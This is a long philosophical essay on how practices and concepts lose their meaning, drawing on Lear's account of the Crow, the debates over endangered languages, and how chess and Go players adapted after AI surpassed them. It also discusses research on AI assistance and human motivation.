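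Lear largely concedes the point in the University of Notre Dame's interview with him, *Radical Hope Retrospective*. He says he does not know what Plenty Coups really meant and was not trying to find out. He wanted to know what Plenty Coups *might* have meant if he was bearing witness to a truth. The book therefore better supports the claim that a culture can end in this way than the claim that Crow culture did. Another warrior, Two Leggings, provides some independent support for the historical claim. He said of the reservation years that "nothing happened after that. We just lived." But his words also reached print through a white writer.

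### Impossible or unintelligible

Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear confuses two ways a way of life can end: by becoming impossible and by becoming unintelligible. People who lose someone they love find their old life impossible and long to have it back, whereas people who fall out of love may be unable to understand what they ever saw in the other person and would be embarrassed to have them back. He says both of Lear's restaurant stories are about impossibility, since the customer can miss her buffalo burgers in either. Her old life would become unintelligible only if she had built it around the burgers and then become a crusading vegetarian who found it inconceivable that anyone should order one. Nancy Sherman, in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, also asks what it means to speak of the "annihilation" of a culture.

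Plenty Coups left his coup-stick at the grave of the Unknown Soldier. Dreyfus asks whether he meant by this that heroic fighting was no longer possible, or that he could no longer see why anyone would fight over land and scalp people. Linderman's book suggests the first, since Plenty Coups says in it that he could tell much more about war and horse-stealing, and he doesn't sound embarrassed by his youth.

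In *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), Lear replies that the threat was to practical intelligibility, which is easy to overlook if we treat the problem as theoretical. An old warrior could explain what counting coups had been, but he could not use it to decide what to do the next morning or to tell a grandson how to become a man worth honouring. This fits what Plenty Coups and Pretty Shield said, though it makes the loss less complete than the kind of loss that interests Dreyfus.

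People whose practice has become impossible know what they are missing. If it had instead become unintelligible in Dreyfus's sense, they would not miss it, although something valuable might still have been lost.

### Radical hope

When Plenty Coups was nine or ten, he went into the Crazy Mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys normally did. Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole (2007) summarise his dream in a review also called *Radical Hope*. All the buffalo disappeared into a hole in the ground, and spotted cattle came out in their place. Then a storm flattened a forest, leaving a single tree, which held the Chickadee's lodge. The Chickadee was the weakest in body but the strongest in mind, and learned by listening to how others had succeeded or failed. The elders concluded that the buffalo would disappear forever and white people would take over the country, but that the Crow might keep their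 land if they listened as the Chickadee did.

Lear finds in this dream what he calls radical hope, a commitment to a future good that people do not yet have the concepts to describe. Ordinary hope is more definite, since a patient who hopes to walk again knows what walking is. Plenty Coups hoped for a good way of being Crow after everything that had made a Crow life good was gone, and he could not say what it would be. Paula Droege (2026), in *S3P6: Radical Hope*, observes that the dream's vagueness was useful because the Crow could start listening and learning at once and work out later what they needed to learn.

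Lear argues that this hope took courage and was not wishful thinking, though the courage was of a different kind from that of the coup-stick. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness, and Lear adapts this into a broader virtue of pursuing the good steadily and realistically while still unsure what it is. Plenty Coups fought alongside the US Army against the Sioux and Cheyenne, but never fully trusted the government. He told young people to study what white people knew, so that white people could not use it to oppress them, and he led delegations to Washington that kept large territories for the Crow. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought cooperating with the government was dishonourable. He supported the Ghost Dance, a ritual intended to remove the whites and bring back the buffalo, and Lear regards this as a flight from reality.

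The Christian theologians Hauerwas and Toole do not accept this preference for pragmatism over martyrdom. They also call Lear's insights "parasitic upon genocide", because he offers the Crow's experience as guidance to the culture that destroyed their way of life. That is a serious objection to Lear's use of "we", but it does not show that the insights are false. Taylor is not sure that people could sustain radical hope without faith in something, such as God, history or human resilience. Plenty Coups had such faith, since he trusted his dream.

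His hope was also more specific than Lear's definition suggests. Plenty Coups said that he had sided with the whites because it was the only way to keep Crow land, an aim his grandfather would have understood. Although he could not foresee how the Crow would live on the land, he knew which land he wanted. This makes his hope easier to defend as reasonable, but it also makes him a less exact model for people who cannot name anything they expect to keep.

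### What the Crow kept and remade

Later Crow history seems to contradict the idea that nothing happened after the buffalo disappeared. In 1941 the Crow took up the Sun Dance again, in a form learned from the Shoshone, their former enemies. They now prayed for healing in the dance, which had once been a prayer for revenge. Crow people still speak their language, though fewer children now grow up with it.

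Counting coups even returned during the Second World War, when Joe Medicine Crow fought in Germany with the US Army. He disarmed an enemy soldier in hand-to-hand combat, led a war party and stole horses from German officers, and Crow elders recognised these as the deeds that make a war chief. Lear's claim that "nothing can count as counting coups" once the world of intertribal warfare broke down therefore looks too strong, although Medicine Crow had an enemy to fight only because of a world war.

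A tribal leader has since applied the idea further from the battlefield. In the Notre Dame interview, Lear describes an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago by Nina Sanders, the first Crow curator in the museum's history, who had struggled for a year over how to show her people's past and present. At the ceremony afterwards, the leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear thinks this was literally true, and that Plenty Coups could not have imagined it. Members of a tradition often decide what its words cover by applying them to new cases, and Crow people were better placed than anyone else to decide this one. That supports Lear's reading, though a sceptic could say that the leader was paying her a graceful compliment.

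It is less clear whether Crow people describe their own history as an ending. When Lear spoke at Little Bighorn College, on the reservation, tribal elders mostly wanted to know how his own people, the Jews, had survived, because they were unsure whether the Crow would still be there in fifty years. Charter Books' *Plenty-coups* describes a new edition of Linderman's book that opens with an introduction by Phenocia Bauerle and Barney Old Coyote Jr., both of the Crow Nation, on what the chief means to Crow people in this century. Perhaps "nothing happened" was true of Plenty Coups and his generation, but stopped being true of the Crow when their descendants found new uses for the old concepts.

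### If the change had been for the better

Few people today would want to bring back scalping, and some will feel that peace was worth the loss of a warrior's honours. The Crow case cannot settle whether it was, because the government imposed the change by force, and the Crow also lost their main source of food and much of their land, and fell into poverty. Nobody can tell how much of their grief was for the coups and how much for the hunger and humiliation.

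One part of Lear's argument holds despite this difficulty. If the Plains tribes had freely agreed to a lasting peace, with enough buffalo for everyone, planting a coup-stick would still have stopped making sense, because it required an enemy. An improvement can therefore destroy a standard of success as thoroughly as a conquest can. Practices that depend on danger or scarcity are the most vulnerable. Nobody can carry out a lifeboat rescue in a world without shipwrecks, but a proof is still a proof even if many machines could have found it, so the grief of mathematicians in 2026 is different in kind from that of Plenty Coups.

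Most people in modern societies also have more to fall back on. Taylor imagines a champion footballer or a virtuoso violinist whose field disappears overnight. The loss would be hard, but they could still be good parents, earn money or work for a cause, because success in those things hardly depends on football or music. A Crow father could not fall back on parenthood in the same way, because bringing up a son had meant making him a warrior. An intelligence explosion might leave modern people with less to fall back on by changing work, scholarship and family life at once. Taylor also warns that people who pride themselves on being able to start again tend to underrate what others lose, and may even think they are doing those others a favour.

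*On Preservation*, an August 2026 essay by Anastasia Berg and Jon Baskin in The Point, applies Lear's account to AI. Berg and Baskin compare counting coups with merit, the concept people use to decide who deserves credit. If young people grow up with machines offering to complete every task, doing the work themselves may come to seem like using a typewriter, and "merit" may lose its meaning. "Authenticity" may lose its meaning too, if nobody can explain why lovers should write their own love letters.

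These examples do not yet show a concept breaking down. Handing in a machine's essay is cheating only because students are still expected to do their own work, and a teacher can enforce that by holding the exam in a room without computers. The Crow could not have restored counting coup in a similar way, because a war staged for that purpose would not have been a real war. The concept of merit would be in danger if people stopped caring who had done the work, which would be closer to Dreyfus's example of falling out of love.

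Berg and Baskin recommend protecting places where people read, write and argue without AI, such as reading groups in the Catskills that allow no technology, rather than waiting for new concepts to appear. Plenty Coups could not have stopped what was happening to his people, but they think there is still time to do this. vishalblog is less optimistic and predicts that even if an intelligence explosion is gradual and goes well, people who do not keep modifying themselves will repeatedly see their practices stop making sense, perhaps including something as basic as bringing up children. If so, Plenty Coups's kind of hope would be harder to sustain, because it depended on later generations having time to settle into a new way of life, and he had been dead for more than eighty years when a Crow leader told a museum curator that she had counted coups.

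## Endangered languages and who should judge their loss

Crow is one of several thousand languages that fewer children now grow up speaking. Study International's *11 severely endangered languages in the world* reports that 3,193 of the 7,159 living languages, or about 45%, are endangered. Mustafa (2026), in *Where are the world's most endangered languages?*, cites a figure of roughly 40% from Ethnologue, a standard reference work, and explains that parents no longer consistently pass these languages on to their children.

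The number that will disappear is harder to estimate. In *Endangered Languages* (1992), by Hale, Krauss and colleagues, the linguist Michael Krauss called a language moribund if children had stopped learning it as their mother tongue. By his count, 149 of the 187 Native languages still spoken in the United States and Canada were moribund. Worldwide estimates ranged from 20% to 50% of some 6,000 languages, and he favoured the higher figure. He considered about 600 safe because they had state support or at least 100,000 speakers.

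People who give up a language usually replace it with one that serves most of the same purposes and gives them more opportunities. This resembles the case Chalmers had in mind, in which something more powerful replaces an old practice. Speakers, their children and outside linguists often disagree about whether the change is a loss, and may even disagree about the state of the language. Linguists class Karuk, a language of northern California with about 25 speakers, as critically endangered, but *Not always about you* (2022) reports that its speakers, who include teachers and archivists, regard it as vital.

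### Damin, Dahalo and a dispute among linguists

Ken Hale had worked on eight languages that were extinct by the time he and Krauss published their essays in the journal *Language*. He argued that a language embodies the intellectual wealth of its speakers. Some of that wealth cannot be translated, because a song or chant may depend on the sounds and grammar of one language.

His example was Damin, which the Lardil people of Mornington Island in northern Australia taught to men during an advanced stage of initiation. Damin kept the grammar of everyday Lardil but replaced all the words. It had fewer than 200 words, so a novice could in principle learn it in a day, yet it could express almost any idea. The words were extremely abstract. Where Lardil has 19 pronouns, Damin had one word for any group that included the speaker and another for any group that did not. One verb covered eating, giving,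 stealing and speaking. Another, identical except for a shorter first syllable, covered harmful actions such as biting and cutting.

The mission on the island banned initiation in the early twentieth century, and by 1960, when Hale first heard of Damin, only a few of the men who had learned it were still alive. The last fluent user died some years before Hale wrote his account. He called the destruction of the tradition a disaster and said that most of the people responsible had not known it existed.

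The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992) that many responsible linguists thought differently. Tanzania, for example, was spreading Swahili to unite its peoples and saw tribalism as a threat, so a visiting linguist who campaigned for tribal languages might be acting irresponsibly. In Kenya, Ladefoged had asked a speaker of Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers, whether his teenage sons spoke it. The man smiled and said that they could still understand it but spoke only Swahili. He was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things that he did not. Ladefoged asked, "Who am I to say that he was wrong?"

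Nancy Dorian, a linguist who had spent many years with the last Gaelic-speaking fishing families of East Sutherland in Scotland, answered Ladefoged in 1993. He wanted linguists to state the facts and leave the politics to others. Dorian doubted that they could, since standing aside while a national language displaces a small one is also a political position. She argued that a language carries much of its speakers' culture, and that later generations may not share the father's view. Once they feel secure in the majority language, they may wish somebody had taught them the old one.

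Hale's claim and Ladefoged's are compatible. The end of Dahalo could be a loss to the world in one respect even if the father was right about what was good for his sons and no linguist had any business telling him otherwise. *On Language Endangerment, once more* (2015), a post on the linguists' blog Humans Who Read Grammars, takes roughly this position. Linguists may record a language, offer help and tell its speakers that it is as good as any other, but if the speakers still want to give it up, the decision is theirs. The post also warns against confusing the death of a language with its death before anyone has recorded it. If only data were lost, good recordings would prevent the loss. There are recordings of Damin, but Hale thought that anyone who revived it from them would be starting a new tradition, because nobody was left who had known the old one in its original setting.

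### What speakers could do with their words

In *Language Loss and Illocutionary Silencing*, the philosopher Ethan Nowak (2019) thinks that something significant would be lost when a language disappears, even if linguists had nothing to learn from it and its speakers suffered no injustice and kept the rest of their culture. He thinks the speakers would lose the ability to perform certain speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising or teasing.

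Nowak begins with the word "Boche", which refers to the same people as "German" but insults them. He is attracted to the view that the difference lies in the word's history, which competent speakers know at least roughly, and not in its meaning. On this view, what a person does with a word can depend on who has used it before and how. Poems are similar, since changing a poem's words or sounds makes it a different poem. If some speech acts depend on associations of this kind, and each language has its own network of them, then some speech acts are possible in only one language. A bilingual speaker might be able to state all the same facts in English but not perform these acts. The last speaker of a language cannot perform them even in that language, because nobody else would recognise them.

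Tasaku Tsunoda's *Language Endangerment and Language Revitalization* (2016) gives an example that fits this account well. Among the Jaru of Western Australia, a man and his mother's brother are expected to joke with each other by exchanging set remarks about the size of the other's private parts. One Jaru man treated Tsunoda as a nephew, and Tsunoda took part in these exchanges. He can easily translate the remarks into English, but the translation does not convey the relationship or the humour.

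Nowak gives two reasons for thinking that this kind of silencing harms people. Everyone has a fundamental interest in being a full member of a community of speakers, and people are usually silenced because their community lacks power. One objection is that every change in a language would then be a loss, including the disappearance of last year's slang. Nowak accepts this but replies that we can tell small losses from large ones.

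Anders Søgaard (2024), in *What is lost when a language dies?*, denies that people need a particular language, or particular cultural knowledge, to do things with words. In his view, speakers keep their abilities, and the loss resembles the extinction of a species because something that evolved over hundreds of years is gone for good. A Jaru man could surely find a way to tease his uncle in English. But Nowak can accept that people will always be able to tease one another and still say that this particular way of doing it has been lost.

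Their disagreement affects who should judge the loss. Søgaard sees it as a loss to the world, so a stranger may be able to judge it as well as a speaker can. Nowak's argument is mainly about people who have lost an ability, and it applies less obviously to the Dahalo speaker's sons, who can perform any speech act that Swahili makes possible. In *Multiculturalism, Autonomy, and Language Preservation*, Nowak adds that people form their social identities largely by deciding how to speak. The sons may therefore have a complaint too, because they had one fewer way of speaking to choose from.

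### Grief in an Alpine valley

Lederman spent the first summer after the release of ChatGPT with his wife's parents in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where the local dialects are dying out. Chestnuts were once a staple food there, and the dialects have words for every stage of preparing them. Boiled chestnuts are *tetighe*, and a porridge of chestnut flour is *skelt* in one village and *pult* in another. Each stretch of about a hundred yards on the path up to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up, too fast to name the places they pass, and some buy chestnuts in a shop.

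Lederman thinks people reasonably grieve for the dialects. But he never hears the young say they wish more people had to stay in the valley and speak them, or the old say they wish they could go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. Life is better now for many of them, though not as good as it could be. He expects to feel much the same about the end of necessary work.

The old people's opinion carries weight because they remember the life they would be going back to. But they may not be judging the dialect itself. Going back fifty years would mean taking the dialect together with the hunger, and someone who refuses that offer might gladly accept one in which their grandchildren spoke the dialect and had plenty to eat. To learn whether they find the loss of the dialect itself acceptable, we would have to ask them separately.

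### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a test for comparing two pleasures. If all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer one, without feeling morally obliged to, then that one is more desirable. Mill thought there could be no appeal from the verdict of these competent judges. He was comparing kinds of pleasure, such as intellectual and bodily ones, but the test extends naturally to ways of life.

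Most people who have judged the fate of small languages would fail Mill's test. The missionaries on Mornington Island knew nothing about Damin. Nora England, another contributor to *Endangered Languages*, once met someone who thought Quechua, the language of the Incas, was primitive because a dictionary of it contained only 5,000 words. The low count was the fault of the linguist who compiled the dictionary. Mill himself wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government*, also from 1861, that a Breton was better off joining the French nation than left "to sulk on his own rocks", though he had never lived as a Breton and did not report asking any Bretons who had tried both ways of life.

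Children who grow up after a language shift usually fail the test too, because they know only the new life. Even the Dahalo speaker passed it only in part, because he knew what it was like to live in Dahalo but, by his own account, had not learned some of the things his sons learned at school. The old people of Val Camonica come closest to passing. Lederman's parents-in-law dried hay by hand as children, and people born there around 1910 washed their clothes at public fountains and lived to see their grandchildren grow up with washing machines.

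After an intelligence explosion, the competent judges would be people who were adults before it and lived long enough afterwards to know the new world well. A fast explosion would produce many more of them than a slow change does, since everyone over a certain age would have lived both ways. But they could not judge until the change had happened, and if people still died of old age, they would all be dead within a lifetime.

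### Habit and preferences that change

People who have lived both ways lived one of them first, usually when young, and this may distort their judgment. Lederman fears that argument will do little to overcome what he calls "the habits of years", and thinks he might be unable to adapt to a world that was better overall. He also describes the bitterness of old people who feel that the young have no idea how easy their lives are. Such feelings could make the old life seem better than it was, or its hardships more valuable.

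Mill noticed the opposite distortion. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant, and wrote that it soon dies in people who have no time or opportunity to exercise it. He thought many people who settle for lower pleasures have not really chosen them, because they can no longer enjoy anything else. Someone who has not spoken a dialect for forty years may likewise have forgotten what was good about it, and would then not be a competent judge of it even though they once spoke it.

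The social theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account of adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, without noticing why he has stopped wanting them. If his distaste is adaptive, he will probably want the grapes again once he finds a ladder, but a ladder would make no difference if he had eaten grapes from that vine and disliked them.

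Elster applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution. If people wanted little beforehand because they could get little, and their wants then grew faster than their incomes, they would be richer but more frustrated. Elster thought their frustration alone would not show that they had been better off before, because their earlier contentment depended on not knowing what they might have had.

The same reasoning counts against some confident predictions about life after AI. Lederman quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has "no doubt" that the jobs of the future will feel important to the people who do them. Both may well be right about how people will feel, but people tend to find importance in whatever is available to them, so we should expect them to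 be satisfied whether or not they have lost something valuable.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem that remains even when nobody is deceiving themselves. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman who does not want children might be very glad of her child if she had one, and equally glad to be childless if she did not. Each preference supports the life that produced it, and it is unclear why either should settle the choice. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This is reasonable advice for an adult considering emigration, but the Dahalo speaker was helping to decide who his sons would become.

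Mill's judges have been through a change of this kind, so their verdict cannot be final in the way he hoped. It is still evidence, and is most convincing when it goes against the bias we would expect. Habit and affection give the old people of Val Camonica every reason to overrate the life of their youth. If they would still not go back to it, that is better evidence about the two lives than their grandchildren's contentment.

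### How free the choice is

The linguist Salikoko Mufwene, in *Language Endangerment*, agrees with Ladefoged. He complains that the literature describes what people lose when they change languages but rarely what they gain. In his view, they are adapting to the economy around them. Low status alone does not kill a language, since speakers of Appalachian English still use it with family and friends and switch to standard English where they need it. A language is in danger when another competes for the same uses and offers better prospects. Dutch and German settlers in the United States also gave up their languages for English, in some cases earlier than Native Americans did. Mufwene doubts that the boarding schools that punished Native American children for speaking their own languages were decisive, and gives more weight to the need for English at work.

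He may be right about the causes, but people can adapt to circumstances that others had no right to impose. Krauss's list of causes runs from genocide and forced assimilation to television, which he called "cultural nerve gas". A family that gives up its language because of television has more choice than one that does so because teachers beat the children. Many cases fall between these. Watson (2016), in *Why some voices are not heard*, describes Rajasthani speakers in Mumbai, including a pupil punished at school for not speaking English and a father who saw no economic benefit in passing on the language. The father made a decision, but schools like that one had helped create the circumstances in which he made it.

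People can also learn a second language without giving up the first. Sunwords' *Loss of language hurts everyone*, a column about Kenya, points out that Dutch children who grow up there learn English and Kiswahili and still speak Dutch. The Dahalo speaker's sons could have gone to school, learned Swahili and kept Dahalo, and their father could have been just as proud. Mufwene would answer that keeping up two languages is a burden when one will do. That is true, but avoiding that burden is a much smaller gain than learning Swahili, and Ladefoged's story is evidence only that the father valued his sons' Swahili.

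We can fairly judge how freely people gave up a language by asking whether they would have done so if keeping it had put them at no disadvantage. If everyone were well provided for after an intelligence explosion, parents would no longer need to give up a language so that their children could find work. Small languages might then do better than they do now. If people still gave them up, that would be better evidence than today's choices that they did not value those languages much.

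Even then, the outcome might not be what most people wanted. A language is useful to a speaker only if others speak it too. Suppose each family in a village would like the dialect to continue, but sees little point in teaching it to a child who will have nobody to speak it with. The families could all freely decide to stop teaching it and all regret the result. There were four children in Lederman's wife's elementary school class, so in a valley like hers, a few such decisions would be enough to end the dialect.

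### Descendants who want the language back

Some descendants work hard to recover languages their families stopped speaking. Alf Palmer, who died in 1981 aged about 100, was the last fluent speaker of Warrungu, an Aboriginal language of Queensland. He told Tsunoda that the language would die with him, and asked him to write it down properly. Since 2002 Tsunoda has given Warrungu lessons to Palmer's family, including his granddaughter and two of his great-granddaughters. In New South Wales, Mary Duroux, a Yuin woman, ended her lament for her people's language, Dyirringan, with the words "To have lost you my language is my greatest shame".

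Such people have lived only the new life, so they fail Mill's test. But their preference cannot be sour grapes, which would mean no longer wanting what they cannot have. Palmer's descendants want a language whose last fluent speaker has died, even though they already speak English, which is far more useful. This is some evidence that the language had a value that English did not replace. Their reasons are seldom practical. Richard Littlebear, a Cheyenne writer whom Tsunoda quotes, says that his people should save their languages for their spiritual relevance, precisely because they seem to have no political or economic relevance. Many Aboriginal Australians also hold that they own their ancestral language even if they cannot speak it, so on their view a community can still have a language that nobody uses.

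There are reasons to be cautious about descendants' judgments. The people who attend lessons are not a fair sample of descendants, and Tsunoda observes that most studies report only the views of enthusiasts, which others in the community may not share. Descendants may also idealise a life they never had to live. What they recover will also differ from what their ancestors lost. Hale thought a new Damin tradition would be exciting, but it would not undo the loss of the old one.

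Parents can have regrets as well. In *When a language gets lost* (2008), Sandile Memela writes that many South Africans who were teenagers during the 1976 Soweto uprising became the first generation of African adults to raise children who could not speak their mother tongue. They had worked hard to give their children a better life, but Memela finds those children "awkward and orphaned". Like the Dahalo speaker, his generation knew the old life and chose much of the new one, but Memela, at least, came to the opposite conclusion.

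### Giving communities a say

UNESCO's 2003 Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage covers things like rituals, crafts and oral traditions. It defines this heritage as the practices, knowledge and skills that communities, groups and sometimes individuals recognise as part of their cultural heritage, so experts cannot decide by themselves what belongs to it. States that join must identify the heritage in their territory with the participation of the communities concerned, and must try to involve the people who create, maintain and pass on a practice in managing it. To nominate a practice for the convention's international lists, a state must show that the community has given its free, prior and informed consent.

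The convention gives communities less power than this may suggest. Only states can nominate practices for the lists, and a committee of states decides which to accept. The convention also excludes any practice that conflicts with human rights, however much the community values it. It covers languages only as a vehicle for other heritage, so it protects storytelling in Dahalo more clearly than the language itself.

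This arrangement gives participants the main say about what a practice is and whether it belongs to them, which they are usually best placed to know. It does not make them the final judges of how much the world would lose if the practice ended, or oblige them to continue it. A value conservative could regret their decision to stop but could not appeal to the convention to overrule it.

A community also needs somebody to speak for it. Keren Rice (2004), in *Ethical issues in linguistic fieldwork*, quotes a warning against leaving decisions about Indigenous people to "those who presume to know what is best for them", and recommends that linguists ask a community's permission before they begin. In one place where she worked in northern Canada, the band council, the local Indigenous government, told her not to pay anyone for their help. When she returned two years later, a woman who had worked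 with her extensively said she would like to do so again, but it was not worth her while without pay. Rice then agreed a rate with her and the others. Since a council can misjudge its members' wishes about pay, it can also misjudge how many of them want their grandchildren to learn their language.

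## Go and chess after machines surpassed every player

Very few chess players gave up the game when machines became better at it. In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. For a few years the best players could still compete with ordinary programs, but in 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, one of Kasparov's successors as champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy for a home computer. A free program on a phone can now beat any human player.

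The Crow lost their way of life by force, and many families gave up a language because they needed work. Chess players faced neither pressure when machines surpassed them, and neither did Go players after 2016. They only stopped being the best at their games, so what they did next is some evidence of how much being the best had mattered.

### Chess since Deep Blue

Lederman remarks that chess has never been more popular, and the figures support him. Chess.com, the largest chess website, reached 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. More than ten million people used it on one day in January 2023. *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix drama about an orphan who becomes a champion, drew 62 million households in its first four weeks in 2020. Memberships overstate the number of players, because people open accounts and forget them. The pandemic and television also probably did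 more for chess than computers did. Still, people have not lost interest in chess since 1997, even though machines play it better.

Computers have made chess easier to watch. Broadcasts show a program's running estimate of who is winning, so a beginner can see that a grandmaster has blundered, sometimes before the grandmaster notices.

The complaints come mostly from people who follow the game at the highest level. Jason Polak, replying to Lederman, says that the world championship has become less interesting because computers have turned so much of it into technical preparation. Before a match, each player and a team of assistants use a program to search for promising openings, which the player memorises, often to a depth of twenty moves or more, so the first hour of a game can be a test of memory. In the discussion of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, an essay by the Go player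 Ashe, one reader observes that some players are lost when the memorised moves run out.

Polak adds that this is why people now play Fischer Random, a form of chess that begins with the pieces behind the pawns in one of 960 arrangements, too many for anyone to prepare for. But Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, announced these rules in 1996, a year before Kasparov's defeat, because he thought people were already memorising too much. Computers made this problem worse, but players could still respond to it, and in 2025 many of the best grandmasters played a series of tournaments under Fischer's rules. Most people who play chess online never prepared much in the first place.

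### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, competing for territory. Go is much older than chess, and many professionals also considered it an art. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators agreed no human would have played the 37th move of the second game. DeepMind's engineers estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would have chosen it. Lee had thought the program only calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him that it was creative.

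Lee retired in 2019, at 36. His most quoted reason is that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he says, "Losing to AI, in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing."

By itself, this reason applies to very few people, because few players could ever hope to be the best. The player ranked 500th in the world was already behind 499 others, so one more makes little difference. Even Lee could still have hoped to be the best human.

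Lee Sedol's other remarks describe a loss that more players could share. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* reports that he thought of Go as an art form and an extension of his own character. In The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he says playing AlphaGo was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall because it had none of the rhythm players feel in each other's games. He also compares learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. If a game is something two people make together, having a correct answer to every position can spoil it for amateurs as well as champions.

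Lee's retirement is weak evidence of how the defeat affected Go, partly because he may have had other reasons. He had left the professional players' association in 2016 after a dispute, and in 2020 he said only that AlphaGo had influenced his decision. The Chinese player Ke Jie kept playing after a heavier defeat. In 2017, when he was 19 and ranked first in the world, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat him 3–0. He wept after the last game, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, but he went on to win more international titles.

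By 2026 Lee sounded less bitter, though not entirely reassured. In 연's *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (2026), a Korean news report from August, he described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI and said there was no need to panic. In March he had demonstrated a new Go program at a start-up's launch event, a setting that may have discouraged him from voicing regrets. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes him as saying that competition with AI was giving way to collaboration, and that AI could make the game easier to take up. In July he told business leaders that he had expected AI to raise everyone's level until no one player dominated. "The opposite happened," he says in Jo's *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (2026). The top players understood and used the programs better, and lower-ranked players could almost never beat them. The AlphaGo of early 2017 had amazed Lee,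 but when the next version appeared he could not even be amazed, because he no longer understood what its moves were for.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, has gained more from AI than anyone. 장 (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* that Lee compares the gap between the two of them to that between heaven and earth. Before a match, Shin spends most of his waking hours with the program KataGo, trying to work out why it recommends the moves it does. He calls this "almost like an ascetic practice" in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026).

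In July 2026 he played three public games against KataGo. He lost the first, in which KataGo's third move so upset his preparation that he wanted to ask for a restart, and won the other two. The result is an encouraging sign of what humans can do, as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) suggests, but the organisers had given him a large head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) explains that the two-stone handicap put him about 18 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, which he won by 11½. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

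Go players have long used handicaps to make a good game between a teacher and a pupil. Observers had thought Shin Jin-seo would do well to win even one game. For three days people did not know who would win, though nobody, including Shin, thought the result made him the stronger player.

### Better moves, or better memories

Lee's answer sheet may have made professionals better at Go, or only better at reciting answers. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move using a Go program stronger than any human. The program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the move the program would have made in the same position. The less the player's move fell short, the better they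 rated the decision. The analysis took 58 billion simulated game patterns.

Professional Go players began to make significantly better decisions after programs surpassed them. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with higher-quality play. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. The timing fits that explanation, but the whole profession got strong programs at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without them.

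TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, reviewed the same data and drew almost the opposite conclusion in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. The fullest version of this argument appears in the discussion of Ashe's essay, which holds that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still copy memorised moves, and that play in the later, decisive part of the game has not improved at all. If players had understood the moves they were copying, they should also have played better once they were on their own. Another reader suggests that the opening may be where AI has produced the most that people can learn. That could be true, but it would still mean that the learning had not carried over to the rest of the game.

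The two sides could test their explanations by giving professionals middle-game positions that they could not have memorized. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that professionals now play openings better than their predecessors did, though nobody has shown that their thinking has improved.

Play can also become more novel and less varied at the same time, since a new move can be what everybody plays within a year. Professionals now copy the moves AI suggests instead of developing their own styles, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, and the Guangzhou report says that players have dropped centuries-old opening patterns. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, which Fanatical Futurist cites, found that Shin Jin-seo's moves matched AI's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. Even Shin chose a different move more than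 60% of the time, but he says his game has changed a lot because he has to follow AI's suggestions to some extent.

Whether this is a loss depends on what a player wants from the game. A reader discussing Ashe's essay quotes a strong chess player who denies that chess has anything to do with art or understanding: "The goal of playing chess is to win chess games." For that player, AI is a better coach. Lee wanted a style of his own, and for someone like him, better openings on average don't make up for losing that.

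### What help does to motivation

People who don't play professionally have less reason to put up with an ascetic practice, and AI help might weaken their wish to do things for themselves. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Suqing Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants did a short task, such as writing an email or a performance review, either alone or with an AI system, and then did a different task alone. AI help improved their work on the first task but not the second. When people who had used AI went on to work alone, their interest in the task for its own sake fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%.

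These are people's own reports about office chores a researcher had set them, and the second task may have been dull mainly by contrast with the first. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Grace Liu and colleagues, measured people's behaviour in randomised trials with 1,222 participants, who worked on problems such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. When the AI was taken away after about ten minutes, those who had used it did worse than people who had never had it, and they were more likely to give up.

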